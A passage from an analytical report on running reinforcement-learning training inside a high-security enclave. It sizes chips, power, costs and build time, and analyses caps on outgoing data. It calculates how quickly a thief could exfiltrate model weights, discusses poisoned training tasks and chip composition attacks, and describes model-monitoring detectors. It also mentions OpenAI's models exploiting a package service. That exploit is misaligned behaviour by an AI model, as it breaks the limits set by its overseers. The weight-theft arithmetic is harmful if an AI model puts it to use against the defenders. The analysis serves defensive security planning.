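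The chips must also encrypt everything they send each other, so that someone tapping a cable cannot read it. Data must arrive at each chip encrypted, and the chip may decrypt it only after blocking the host server's access to the relevant memory. An attacker who took over the server would then still be unable to read the weights.

### Where each part of an RL run would go

Thiergart and colleagues' rule on direct access to weights is clear enough to determine whether most parts of an RL run belong inside the enclave, although they do not go through those parts individually.

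| Part | Location | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer chips | Enclave | They hold the weights and the data needed to continue training |
| Rollout chips | Enclave | Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model |
| Checkpoint storage | Enclave | It holds complete copies of the model |
| Evaluation machines | Enclave | Testing a checkpoint means running it |
| Monitoring | Mostly enclave | Some detectors read the model's internal activity |
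| Judge models | Enclave if the judge is a covered model | A less sensitive judge can run elsewhere on the network |
| Environments | Air-gapped network, outside the enclave | They run code that the model has only just written |
| Copies of the web and of software packages | Air-gapped network, outside the enclave | They hold no weights |

A layout like Composer 2's, with rollouts on another company's clusters, would break these rules. Even if every cluster had been its own enclave, Cursor could not have sent new weights to the clusters over a direct connection.

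Environments have to stay outside the enclave because they run programs the model has only just written, which nobody can test and sign in time. The draft treats experiments run by AI models the same way, placing them on confined machines on the wider network. Simple scoring programs can run inside the enclave. For example, a program that compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one never changes, so the developer can have it signed. Mathematics training without tools could therefore take place almost entirely inside the enclave, while training on programming or computer use requires constant traffic across its boundary.

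Environments kept outside the enclave would still be expensive to house, because the draft requires any machine with network access to protected information to be in one of the hardened areas, and the model's outputs count as protected information. Reflection would have needed guarded rooms with no outside connection for the equivalent of the 20-odd clusters that ran Beam's environments.

Those servers would also need local copies of everything the tasks normally download. Programming tasks rely on software packages, so the network needs its own package service, like the one that OpenAI's models exploited in July. In an air-gapped network, a model could not use that service to reach the outside, but staff would have to bring in new packages. New data first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for material that could sabotage or manipulate a model, and people review whatever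 the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so a state might still get poisoned training tasks into the network even if it could not steal the weights.

The base checkpoint carries a similar risk if the company pretrained it at a less secure site. An intruder there could have tampered with the training data or the weights, and moving the checkpoint into the enclave would not undo the damage.

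Monitoring increases the number of AI chips the enclave needs. OpenAI's system checks every token with detectors that read the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. For Beam's 8,576 rollout chips, 20% would be about 1,700 more. The detectors have to run alongside the model, and the investigators read its reasoning, so moving them out of the enclave would increase outgoing traffic.

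### The limit on outgoing data

That traffic matters because the draft calls for a physical device that caps how fast data can leave an enclave. Even an intruder who fully controlled the computers inside would need an impractically long time to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the cap, so each company has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

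DeepSeek-R1 shows how tight such a cap could be. The model has about 670 billion weights, which take up roughly 0.7 terabytes at one byte each. Suppose DeepSeek had wanted the theft of a full copy to take at least a year. The cap would then be about 1.9 gigabytes a day, or 180 kilobits per second. The share of the rollout text that could leave during training is:

share = (size of weights ÷ size of text) × (length of run ÷ time to leak a full copy)

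The two RL runs behind R1 lasted 278 hours in total, and in that time the cap would have let out about 22 gigabytes. Epoch AI's early estimate of 2 trillion generated tokens comes to 4 terabytes at two bytes each, nearly six times the size of the weights, and only 0.6% of that could have left. DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that the runs generated more like 170 to 340 billion tokens, or 0.34 to 0.68 terabytes. That is no larger than the weights, but still only 3–7% of it could have left.

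For a model like R1 this need not be a serious problem, because most of the text is reasoning that outside systems don't need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning before anything crosses the boundary, or processing results inside and sending out only a summary. They also suggest moving systems with heavy traffic into the enclave, but an environment that runs code the model writes cannot move there without breaking the rule on signed software.

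Training on long tasks with tools is harder to fit under the cap. Beam's weights take up about 1 terabyte, so a cap that made copying them out take a year would allow 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 77 gigabytes over the four weeks of RL. For 100 million rollouts, that is about 770 bytes each, roughly a paragraph of plain text. A rollout that edits several files and runs a few dozen commands would need much more. If each rollout sent 20 kilobytes, the total would be 2 terabytes, and a cap high enough to allow that would also let a full copy of the weights out in two weeks.

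A thief using the whole connection could copy the model in two weeks, but this would halt training and somebody would notice. At 5% of the traffic, the theft would take about nine months. With a cap this loose, the company would depend on its monitoring to spot the theft, although the cap is meant to work even when monitoring fails. The draft addresses the problem in general terms, by assuming that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave and requiring other controls where it is not.

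Compressing the outgoing commands would make it easier to stay under the cap, and so would using a larger model. The cap can rise with the size of the weights, but a command to edit a file is about the same length whichever model writes it. Frontier models with several trillion weights could therefore have much more room under the cap than Beam, unless they also need many more rollouts.

Isolating only the last stage of training requires an even tighter cap on outgoing data, because a thief who already has the base model needs only the weights that RL changed. If those are 5–30% of the total, a cap that would make copying the full model take a year would delay the thief only 18 to 110 days, plus some time to copy the list of their positions. To restore the full year, the company would have to cut the cap to between a twentieth and a third of its original level. The draft sets the cap by the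 size of the full model, which is too loose when a thief may already have most of it.

### Training across several enclaves

The same cap makes it harder for a company to spread one RL run over several sites. Data too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media, such as a guarded case of disk drives. Thiergart and colleagues think geographically distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. Their "speculative example" of a workaround is RL in which separate sites synchronise once a day by physical media.

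The difficulty would be delay, not the amount of data, since a full 14.5-terabyte checkpoint of Beam fits on a few drives. A run that updates every ten minutes makes 144 updates in a day. If an enclave only produced rollouts and received new weights once a day, its weights would soon be behind by far more than Xiaomi's limit of four versions.

Sending only the changed weights over the network would not help much. Cursor's updates for its trillion-weight model were a few gigabytes each. If network traffic is capped so that sending a 2-terabyte model would take a year, the cap allows about 5.5 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly one update.

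Daily synchronisation would make more sense if each enclave had its own trainer as well as its own rollout chips. The sites could then train separately for a day and merge their models. Reflection merged two versions of Beam in a separate stage, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would learn well if its developer merged separately trained versions every day for weeks.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they list this among the questions they most want help with. If one could, the rule on physical media might be relaxed. Under the current draft, a company should plan to put all of a run's trainer and rollout chips in one enclave.

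### What current chips lack

No company could fully comply with the draft using the AI chips now on sale. Thiergart and colleagues use the example of Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300s that Reflection used for Beam. The draft requires the AI chip to protect its own memory and check its own software without relying on the server around it, but Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor for both. Chip makers also generally exclude physical attacks from what their security features cover, whereas under the draft, chips should detect tampering and, where necessary, erase their secrets.

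Existing chips also have no defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a compromised server gives the chip a series of operations that are each permitted but together leak data. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, developers could combine many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, either alone or together. The second approach would not need the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write. It might suit a finished model, which repeats the same calculations, better than RL, where developers keep changing the code.

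The standard is also unfinished. Version 0.1, released in March 2026, covers only the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and chips. Later versions will add many other controls. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but their being acknowledged does not imply that they or their employers endorse it. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security features take years to develop and must be part of a chip's design before manufacturing starts, so a company that hopes to meet that date would need to be talking to chip makers already.

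## From a run's figures to the size of an enclave

The draft SL5 rules require all of a run's trainer and rollout chips to sit in one enclave. A company can calculate how many chips that is by dividing the run's chip-hours by the hours it is prepared to wait. The largest developers have not published these figures or a chip count for an RL enclave, so the enclave sizes, power and costs given here are calculations from stated assumptions.

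### Chips, then power

The number of chips is:

chips = chip-hours ÷ (24 × days × share of time available)

The share of time available allows for time lost to crashes, restarts and repairs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the final RL run took about four days, or roughly 80 hours. If both figures are exact, the chips were working on the run for 80 of 96 hours, or 83% of the time. Reflection's figure for pretraining Beam was 77%. Chip-hours calculated from FLOP leave out the lost time, but those taken from a company's records often include it already, in which case the share should be 1.

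For power, the factors that Epoch AI used for Grok 4 cover the chip itself, the other hardware and the cooling:

700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 kilowatts per H100

The average draw is lower, at 1.3 kilowatts, but the building's electrical supply must handle the peak. The cooling factor may be too low for an enclave, because a small building full of shielded racks is unlikely to match Google's efficiency. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, each H100 needs 2.0 kilowatts, so the power figures here could easily be a sixth too low.

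### Three runs of very different sizes

The table applies the calculation to DeepSeek's disclosed runs, to the range of estimates for GPT-5 and to xAI's claim about Grok 4, read as meaning equal chip-hours. It assumes that the chips are always available and, for GPT-5, that utilisation is 10%.

| RL run | H100-hours | Days allowed | Chips (calculated) | Peak power (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
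| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | 142,000 | 30 | 200 | 0.3 MW |
| GPT-5, lowest estimate | 12.7 million | 90 | 5,900 | 10 MW |
| GPT-5, highest estimate | 93 million | 90 | 43,000 | 73 MW |
| Grok 4 | 123 million | 26 | 200,000 | 341 MW |
| Grok 4 | 123 million | 51 | 100,000 | 170 MW |
| Grok 4 | 123 million | 90 | 57,000 | 97 MW |
| Grok 4 | 123 million | 256 | 20,000 | 34 MW |

DeepSeek's two runs would fit on 25 servers with eight chips each, which would take up a room. The company might need a few more servers, because the chips also have to hold the model in memory. A full checkpoint of Beam was about 14 times as large as its weights. At the same ratio, R1's weights and other training state would take up about 19 terabytes, while 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold only 16. The company could keep part of this in the servers' ordinary memory, but that would slow training somewhat. DeepSeek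 actually used 512 chips and finished much sooner than it would have with 200.

The two GPT-5 rows differ by a factor of seven because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-5's RL used relative to its pretraining. If the base model was GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report, the added training comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, that is 34 million H100-hours, which would require 15,600 chips drawing 27 megawatts for 90 days. This is a convenient middle case, but it comes from subtracting one rough estimate from another.

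Even an enclave with 20,000 H100s, which would be a very large secure facility, would need more than eight months for the Grok 4 run. xAI's full cluster could have finished the same run in under four weeks. Eight months is also longer than the gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released about five months apart.

The calculation assumes that doubling the number of chips halves the number of days, which is only roughly true for RL. A small cluster wastes less time than a large one waiting for slow rollouts, so it may need fewer than 256 days, while 200,000 chips might need more than 26.

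### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the middle case for GPT-5, each input can be changed on its own to see how far the answer moves.

| Input | Range | Chips (calculated) | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,900 to 43,000 | 7.3 |
| Days allowed | 165 to 30 | 8,500 to 47,000 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 5% | 7,800 to 31,000 | 4 |
| Share of time available | 100% to 77% | 15,600 to 20,300 | 1.3 |

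The 30-day figure is close to the length of the longest RL runs for which a length has been published. The 165-day figure comes from the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, whose training was mostly pretraining. The utilisation range comes from the main text of Denain and Wu. With the 1–10% range in their appendix, utilisation would affect the chip count more than any other input, and at 1% the middle case would need 156,000 chips.

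The enclave needs about 1,600 chips if every favourable value applies at once, and about 335,000 if every unfavourable value does. An outsider therefore can't say whether GPT-5's RL would have fitted in a modest server hall or needed one of the largest data centres in the world, although the extremes are less likely than values in between.

A company planning its own enclave is in a much better position because it knows how much RL it did last time and can measure how well the chips ran. It has to decide how long it can wait, and its security and product teams will probably disagree about that. Allowing 90 days instead of 30 cuts the building to a third of the size but gives competitors two more months.

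Improving utilisation is worth some engineering effort before construction begins. Raising it from 5% to 10% halves the number of chips needed, as doubling the time allowed would, but without delaying the model. Utilisation may start lower in an enclave, though, because encrypted links between chips and restrictions on debugging could both slow the run.

### Downtime, monitors and trial runs

The 15,600 chips in the middle case are enough only for a run in which nothing breaks, nobody monitors the model and the first attempt succeeds. If Beam's 77% applies, the company needs 20,300 chips to finish in the same 90 days.

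OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute. If 82% of the chips produce rollouts, as in Beam's run, monitoring increases the number of chips by about 16%, to a total of 23,600.

Trial runs could add more than both. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training recipes work. Experiments on small models can run outside the enclave, but full-size tests, such as Xiaomi's comparison of router settings, must run inside it.

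If the enclave has room for one full-size trial alongside the main run, the number of chips doubles to about 47,000, which would draw 80 megawatts. The doubling is a guess. A company could instead run its trials on the same chips before the main run, which would add weeks to the schedule but require no extra hardware.

The environments need ordinary processors. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes one of the Fairwater data centres that Microsoft built for OpenAI. There, a 48-megawatt building for processors and storage supports a 295-megawatt cluster of AI chips, a ratio of about one to six. At that ratio, the middle case needs another 13 megawatts, for a total of roughly 93.

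Fairwater is not a pure RL site, and its extra building also stores data, so the ratio for an RL facility could be higher or lower. Wong and Patel expect it to rise, because AI chips are gaining performance per watt much faster than ordinary processors. They also report that leading AI companies were running out of ordinary processors for RL in early 2026 and competing with cloud providers to buy more. The servers containing these processors would take up guarded rooms outside the enclave.

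Together, these allowances raise the middle case from 27 megawatts to 93, although the run itself hasn't changed. A published run size is therefore a minimum for the facility, and a company that built only to that size would probably end up doing some of the sensitive work elsewhere.

### The same run on current chips

A new enclave would use newer chips than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The B300, the AI chip in the GB300 systems that trained Beam, is a better guide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records an expansion of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, on 1 November. The site gained 100,800 B300s, which added computing equal to 255,000 H100s, 206 megawatts of IT power (for the computing hardware but not the cooling) and $7.8 billion of capital cost. Each B300 therefore provides as much computing as about 2.5 H100s, draws 2.0 kilowatts and costs about $77,000,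 including its share of the site.

On these figures, completing Grok 4's RL in 90 days would take about 22,500 B300s instead of 57,000 H100s. Including cooling, at Epoch's factor of 1.2, the B300s would draw 55 megawatts and the H100s 97. An enclave with 20,000 B300s could finish in about 101 days, compared with 256 days on 20,000 H100s.

The conversion uses the chips' peak arithmetic speed, which rollouts seldom come near, so newer chips may help RL more than the factor of 2.5 suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for generating long rollouts. The trainer's work would benefit less from newer chips than rollout generation would.

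Newer chips make the old run easier to host, but not a current one, because a developer that buys B300s for its enclave will also have them in its other data centres.

### A classified machine of about the right size

The closest existing counterpart to such an enclave is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025), it cost $600 million and handles classified work on the American nuclear stockpile. The technical profile *El Capitan* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips and a power draw of 34.8 megawatts at peak and 30 megawatts on a standard benchmark.

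El Capitan's MI300A chips each have about the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100, so it has roughly as many H100-equivalents as a 90-day run would need under the highest GPT-5 estimate. If its chips performed as well as H100s in practice, it could do Grok 4's RL in about 115 days. The American government therefore already operates a classified computer on the scale needed for all but the largest of these runs.

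El Capitan is also compact. Its chips fill 87 cabinets, with 512 in each, as many as DeepSeek used for all of R1. At Reflection's 64 chips to a rack, the same number would fill nearly 700 racks, each of which would need its own shielding under the draft SL5 standard. A dense design could therefore require much less metal for shielding. Axios also reports that a smaller related machine for unclassified work, Tuolumne, sits in the same data centre, so a laboratory can evidently keep classified and unclassified machines on one site.

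El Capitan is good evidence that a secure operator can power, cool and run tens of thousands of AI-capable chips, but weaker evidence about SL5. It runs simulations, whereas a reinforcement learning run continually writes new programs and sends them to thousands of other machines to run. The laboratory also had no reason to design for SL5's requirements, such as those on how each chip protects its own memory, because the standard's first draft only appeared in 2026.

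### Commercial clusters are much larger

xAI's two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, are far beyond that scale. They now belong to SpaceXAI, the business formed when SpaceX took over xAI.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Power | Capital cost | Days for Grok 4's RL (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | ≈44,500 | 35 MW | $0.6 billion | 115 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion | 19 |
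| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 5 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,900 MW | – | 3 |

The figures for the two sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), and the power figures exclude cooling. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the most of any site it tracks. Epoch works partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The last column measures capacity and is not a forecast, because it assumes that RL would spread perfectly over more than a million chips, which it would not.

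In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for the same date were 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The 57,000 H100s that could do Grok 4's RL in 90 days were equal to about 3% of OpenAI's fleet, or 9% of SpaceXAI's. Fleets have grown since then, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each end 2026 with around four times the computing capacity they had a year earlier.

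A leading developer therefore has plenty of chips for an enclave that can handle a run like Grok 4's, but it may not be free to move them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Since about June 2026, Anthropic has used all of Colossus 1, which belongs to a direct competitor. To set up an enclave, a company in this position would have to buy its own chips or persuade a data center's owner to rebuild part of the site to meet the company's rules.

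More recent RL runs may also have been larger than Grok 4's. In SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) discuss claims that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 GB200s, the generation before the GB300. They say that only the RL took place there and that it "never achieved that scale", which presumably means that no single job used all the chips. NVIDIA says the cluster completed several large training runs but doesn't say how many chips each used.

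By Epoch's conversion, the full cluster equals about 250,000 H100s and could do Grok 4's RL in 20 days. If GPT-5.5's run used a tenth of the cluster, an enclave the size of El Capitan would have been easily large enough. If it used most of the cluster for a month, the run was larger than Grok 4's and would have taken most of six months on El Capitan.

### What it would cost

No company appears to have published a budget for an SL5 training facility. Nevo estimates that a full-scale one would cost tens of billions of dollars, but sites of that size already cost that much without SL5 security. Colossus 2, for example, had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026. His estimate is therefore little help in working out how much the security itself would add.

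Commercial prices give a lower limit on the cost of an enclave. Epoch's estimates for Abilene, the first phase of Colossus 2 and a smaller Meta site in Aiken range from $77,000 to $85,000 per chip of the current or previous generation. At $80,000 per chip, an enclave for GPT-5's RL over 90 days would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.4 billion, and one for Grok 4's about $1.8 billion. The middle case for GPT-5, with its monitors and trial run, would cost about $1.5 billion before adding the ordinary processors. Shielding, guards, encryption equipment and the staff who test and sign software would add to these costs.

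El Capitan looks cheap by comparison, at about $13,500 per chip, but it is a poor guide to today's prices. The laboratory ordered it in 2019, before demand for AI chips boomed, and its building already existed.

Renting the chips for Grok 4's RL would have cost about $245 million, at $2 per H100-hour. Building an enclave to do the same work costs seven times as much, so it makes financial sense only if the company uses it repeatedly. The company could run the finished model there between RL phases, which would suit a plan that keeps the finished weights inside anyway. But time spent serving users would be unavailable for trials for the next model.

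Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026, and a company with that budget can afford $2 billion. Even if security doubled the price, the slower work would probably be a bigger obstacle than the money.

### How long it would take to build

Commercial builders have become very fast. xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in April 2024, and Epoch counts 100,000 H100s there by early September. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, say construction took 122 days. xAI bought an existing warehouse for its next site in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling there by 22 August. Ontiveros and colleagues say that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months to reach the same stage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

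Most of the enclaves calculated above would be smaller than any of these. Epoch's ranking generally includes only sites planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more, and an enclave for the middle case would fall just short of that. Finding 30 or 90 megawatts of power is much easier than finding a gigawatt. xAI needed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to a year without a permit.

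But xAI's methods would be hard to repeat in a secure building. An old factory may not have the continuous walls, floors and ceilings that the draft standard requires, and temporary equipment from many suppliers gives an attacker more ways in. The interior would probably take longest. Epoch AI's construction estimates normally include 150 days between finishing a roof and switching on the first computers, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. For an enclave, that work also includes radio shielding, controlled entrances and inspections of whatever comes in.

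El Capitan gives some idea of the pace of a classified project. Livermore began installing it in the second half of 2023 and finished in November 2024, so installing roughly 44,500 chips took at least ten months in a data centre that already had power and guards. xAI installed more than twice as many in under five months. Security alone does not explain the difference, because El Capitan also used a new kind of chip and had to pass a laboratory's acceptance tests. A new RL enclave would face similar delays, and its building would also have to be constructed. One to two years from the start of work seems a reasonable guess if suitable chips exist, and longer if the company has to wait for chips with the protections the draft requires.

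## Whether an enclave would still be large enough when finished

A company that starts work on an enclave now has to size it for RL runs that nobody has planned yet. Construction alone would probably take one to two years, and the SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Even without SL5 security, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Two and a half years from design to first run is therefore a reasonable assumption. In that time, frontier RL phases could grow more than thirtyfold or hardly at all, depending on which forecast is right.

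### Tenfold every few months, then fourfold a year

In May 2025, shortly after o3's tenfold increase in RL compute over o1, Epoch AI estimated that growth at that rate could last only about another year. RL compute could grow tenfold every three to five months only because it started as a small part of training. Epoch put the largest training runs of the time above 10²⁶ FLOP and thought RL probably used more than a thousandth as much, so RL would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, a company could expand RL only as fast as training as a whole, which was growing about fourfold a year.

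Epoch illustrated this with its early estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which turned out to be 6 to 12 times too high. Correcting it adds about one more tenfold step, or three to five months, which hardly affects the argument.

Two months later, xAI said that Grok 4's RL had reached the scale of pretraining. The evidence on other companies is weaker. In November 2025, Ord wrote in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far off. He also noticed that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on two benchmarks, a gap similar to the one between o1 and o3. This is consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, though a better base model or better tasks could have had the same effect. Kourabi and Patel's low estimates for Google suggest that at least one leading company was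 well behind.

There is little direct evidence for 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. Epoch now estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, but that is an average since 2020, and Epoch acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Larger runs may well have gone undisclosed. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a run that used a constant share of it would have grown just as fast. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete, frontier-scale post-training is rapidly moving out of reach for less well-funded researchers, as pretraining had by early 2023.

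RL can also grow past the point where it equals pretraining, as it did in chip-hours for Beam. A company that had reached equality could almost double its RL compute again by moving nearly all its training compute to RL, and any growth in its total compute would add to that.

### Two and a half years of growth in chips and megawatts

Fourfold growth a year for two and a half years multiplies the FLOP by 4^2.5, or 32. The enclave does not need 32 times as many chips, because chips improve in the meantime. If the length of the run and the utilisation stay the same:

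growth in chips = growth in FLOP ÷ growth in speed per chip

Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed per chip has risen by 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. Over two and a half years, that multiplies speed by 2.2, so the enclave needs about 15 times as many chips. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation, quotes an Epoch figure of 60% a year for the chips in leading AI supercomputers. At that rate, the enclave would need ten times as many chips.

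Power grows at about the same rate as the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so 32 times the FLOP needs about 14 times the power. Epoch estimates that the computing capacity of OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while its power grew 9.5-fold, which means its efficiency improved by about 34% a year.

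The table applies these rates to an enclave that could complete Grok 4's RL in 90 days today. That enclave would need 22,500 B300s, which would draw 55 megawatts and cost $1.8 billion. For chips, the table uses Rahman's figure, and for cost, it uses Epoch's 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar.

| Growth in RL compute | FLOP after 2.5 years | Chips (calculated) | Peak power (calculated) | Cost (calculated) |
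|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 56 times | 580,000 | 1,300 MW | $37 billion |
| Fourfold a year | 32 times | 330,000 | 760 MW | $21 billion |
| One more tenfold increase | 10 times | 100,000 | 240 MW | $7 billion |
| None | unchanged | 10,000 | 24 MW | $0.7 billion |

With fourfold growth, an enclave for one RL run would draw about half as much power as Colossus 2, the largest site Epoch tracks, does now. Monitoring, trial runs and environments would add to this. In the middle case for GPT-5, they more than tripled the power. The estimate is also cautious because it starts from Grok 4, whose RL run is already seventeen months old.

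Longer runs would reduce these figures. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year, which is partly why the power needed to train frontier models has only doubled each year. Combined with a 1.4-fold yearly gain in efficiency, this gives roughly fourfold growth in compute. If RL phases lengthened at the same rate as training time, the 90 days would become about 210 and the enclave would need 330 megawatts instead of 760. But Epoch thinks training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027.

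Growth would continue after the enclave opened. At fourfold growth a year, an enclave that was exactly the right size on its first day would need almost three times as much power a year later, even if the company replaced every chip with a newer one.

### Ord's case that cheap growth is nearly over

Ord argues that RL has grown quickly because it was cheap, and that each increase brings companies little improvement. He estimates from OpenAI's o1 charts that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. In those charts, 100 times more reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, nearly twice the gain from 100 times more RL. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. On these figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores about as much as letting the model reason three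 times as long.

Ord also estimates how much RL alone would match one generation of GPT progress. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that this is worth roughly 1,000 times more reasoning, which by Ord's rule would take a million times more RL. He thinks companies have already increased RL about a millionfold without more than doubling total training compute, because RL started from almost nothing. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. That calculation doesn't depend on the millionfold estimate, which is the least reliable of his figures because it combines several rough conversions.

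The returns may be poor because RL gives a model very little to learn from. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord calculates that a model in pretraining can learn roughly 3 bits from each token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, to learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Ord cautions that these are upper limits and that one useful bit may be worth more than many trivial ones. A constant disadvantage of this kind would make RL need more compute but wouldn't make its returns diminish any faster. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to do that, which could happen as companies move to longer tasks.

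Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data behind Ord's comparison are limited and, more importantly, that better methods can greatly increase the returns to RL. It attributed much of the likely progress since o1 and o3 to better and more varied tasks, and said companies had put much of their effort into new subjects instead of higher scores in mathematics and programming. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year, so long reasoning might not stay expensive. For example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell to roughly a third between April and December 2025.

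Neither side's argument guarantees that the enclave could be small. Ord allows for one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute after GPT-5. Two would raise the middle estimate for GPT-5 to 3.4 billion H100-hours. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach a similar figure, 3.9 billion, in two and a half years. Companies may also keep spending on RL despite poor returns if the alternatives are worse.

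If Ord is right that most gains will come from longer reasoning, the enclave may need more chips to run the finished model, since the plan is to keep its weights inside. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), some recent models keep improving when they reason for much longer than they did in training. Such models could need less RL, but each use would take more computing.

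### The supply of tasks and chips

A shortage of good tasks could slow RL even if a company has the chips. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, which builds RL environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. At that rate, the $245 million of computing for Grok 4's RL would have covered about 100,000 tasks, and a run 32 times as large would need 3.3 million. People in the industry quoted Barber and Denain prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 3.3 million tasks would cost between $0.7 billion and $6.5 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, so a leading company could probably find the money.

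High-quality tasks are harder to buy. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that their main difficulty was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that writing a scoring program a model cannot cheat takes many attempts. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and a developer might drop one when the model solves it about 70% of the time. However, a developer can still use more compute by repeating tasks or choosing longer ones. A shortage of tasks is therefore more likely to reduce the benefit of a large run than to prevent a company from attempting one.

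The supply of chips could slow growth later. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. They would then have to slow to the industry's pace, unless investment in chips and data centres more than doubled every year. This limit will probably come too late to help an enclave that opens in 2029, but it might apply during the enclave's working life.

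### ScaleRL and the predictable ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how performance changes as RL gets larger. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to compare methods, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For a given model and set of tasks, the share of problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

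score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B measures how steeply it improves. If B is 2, which is close to the value for ScaleRL in one set of tests, the model has made 90% of its possible gain when C is three times M and 99% when C is ten times M.

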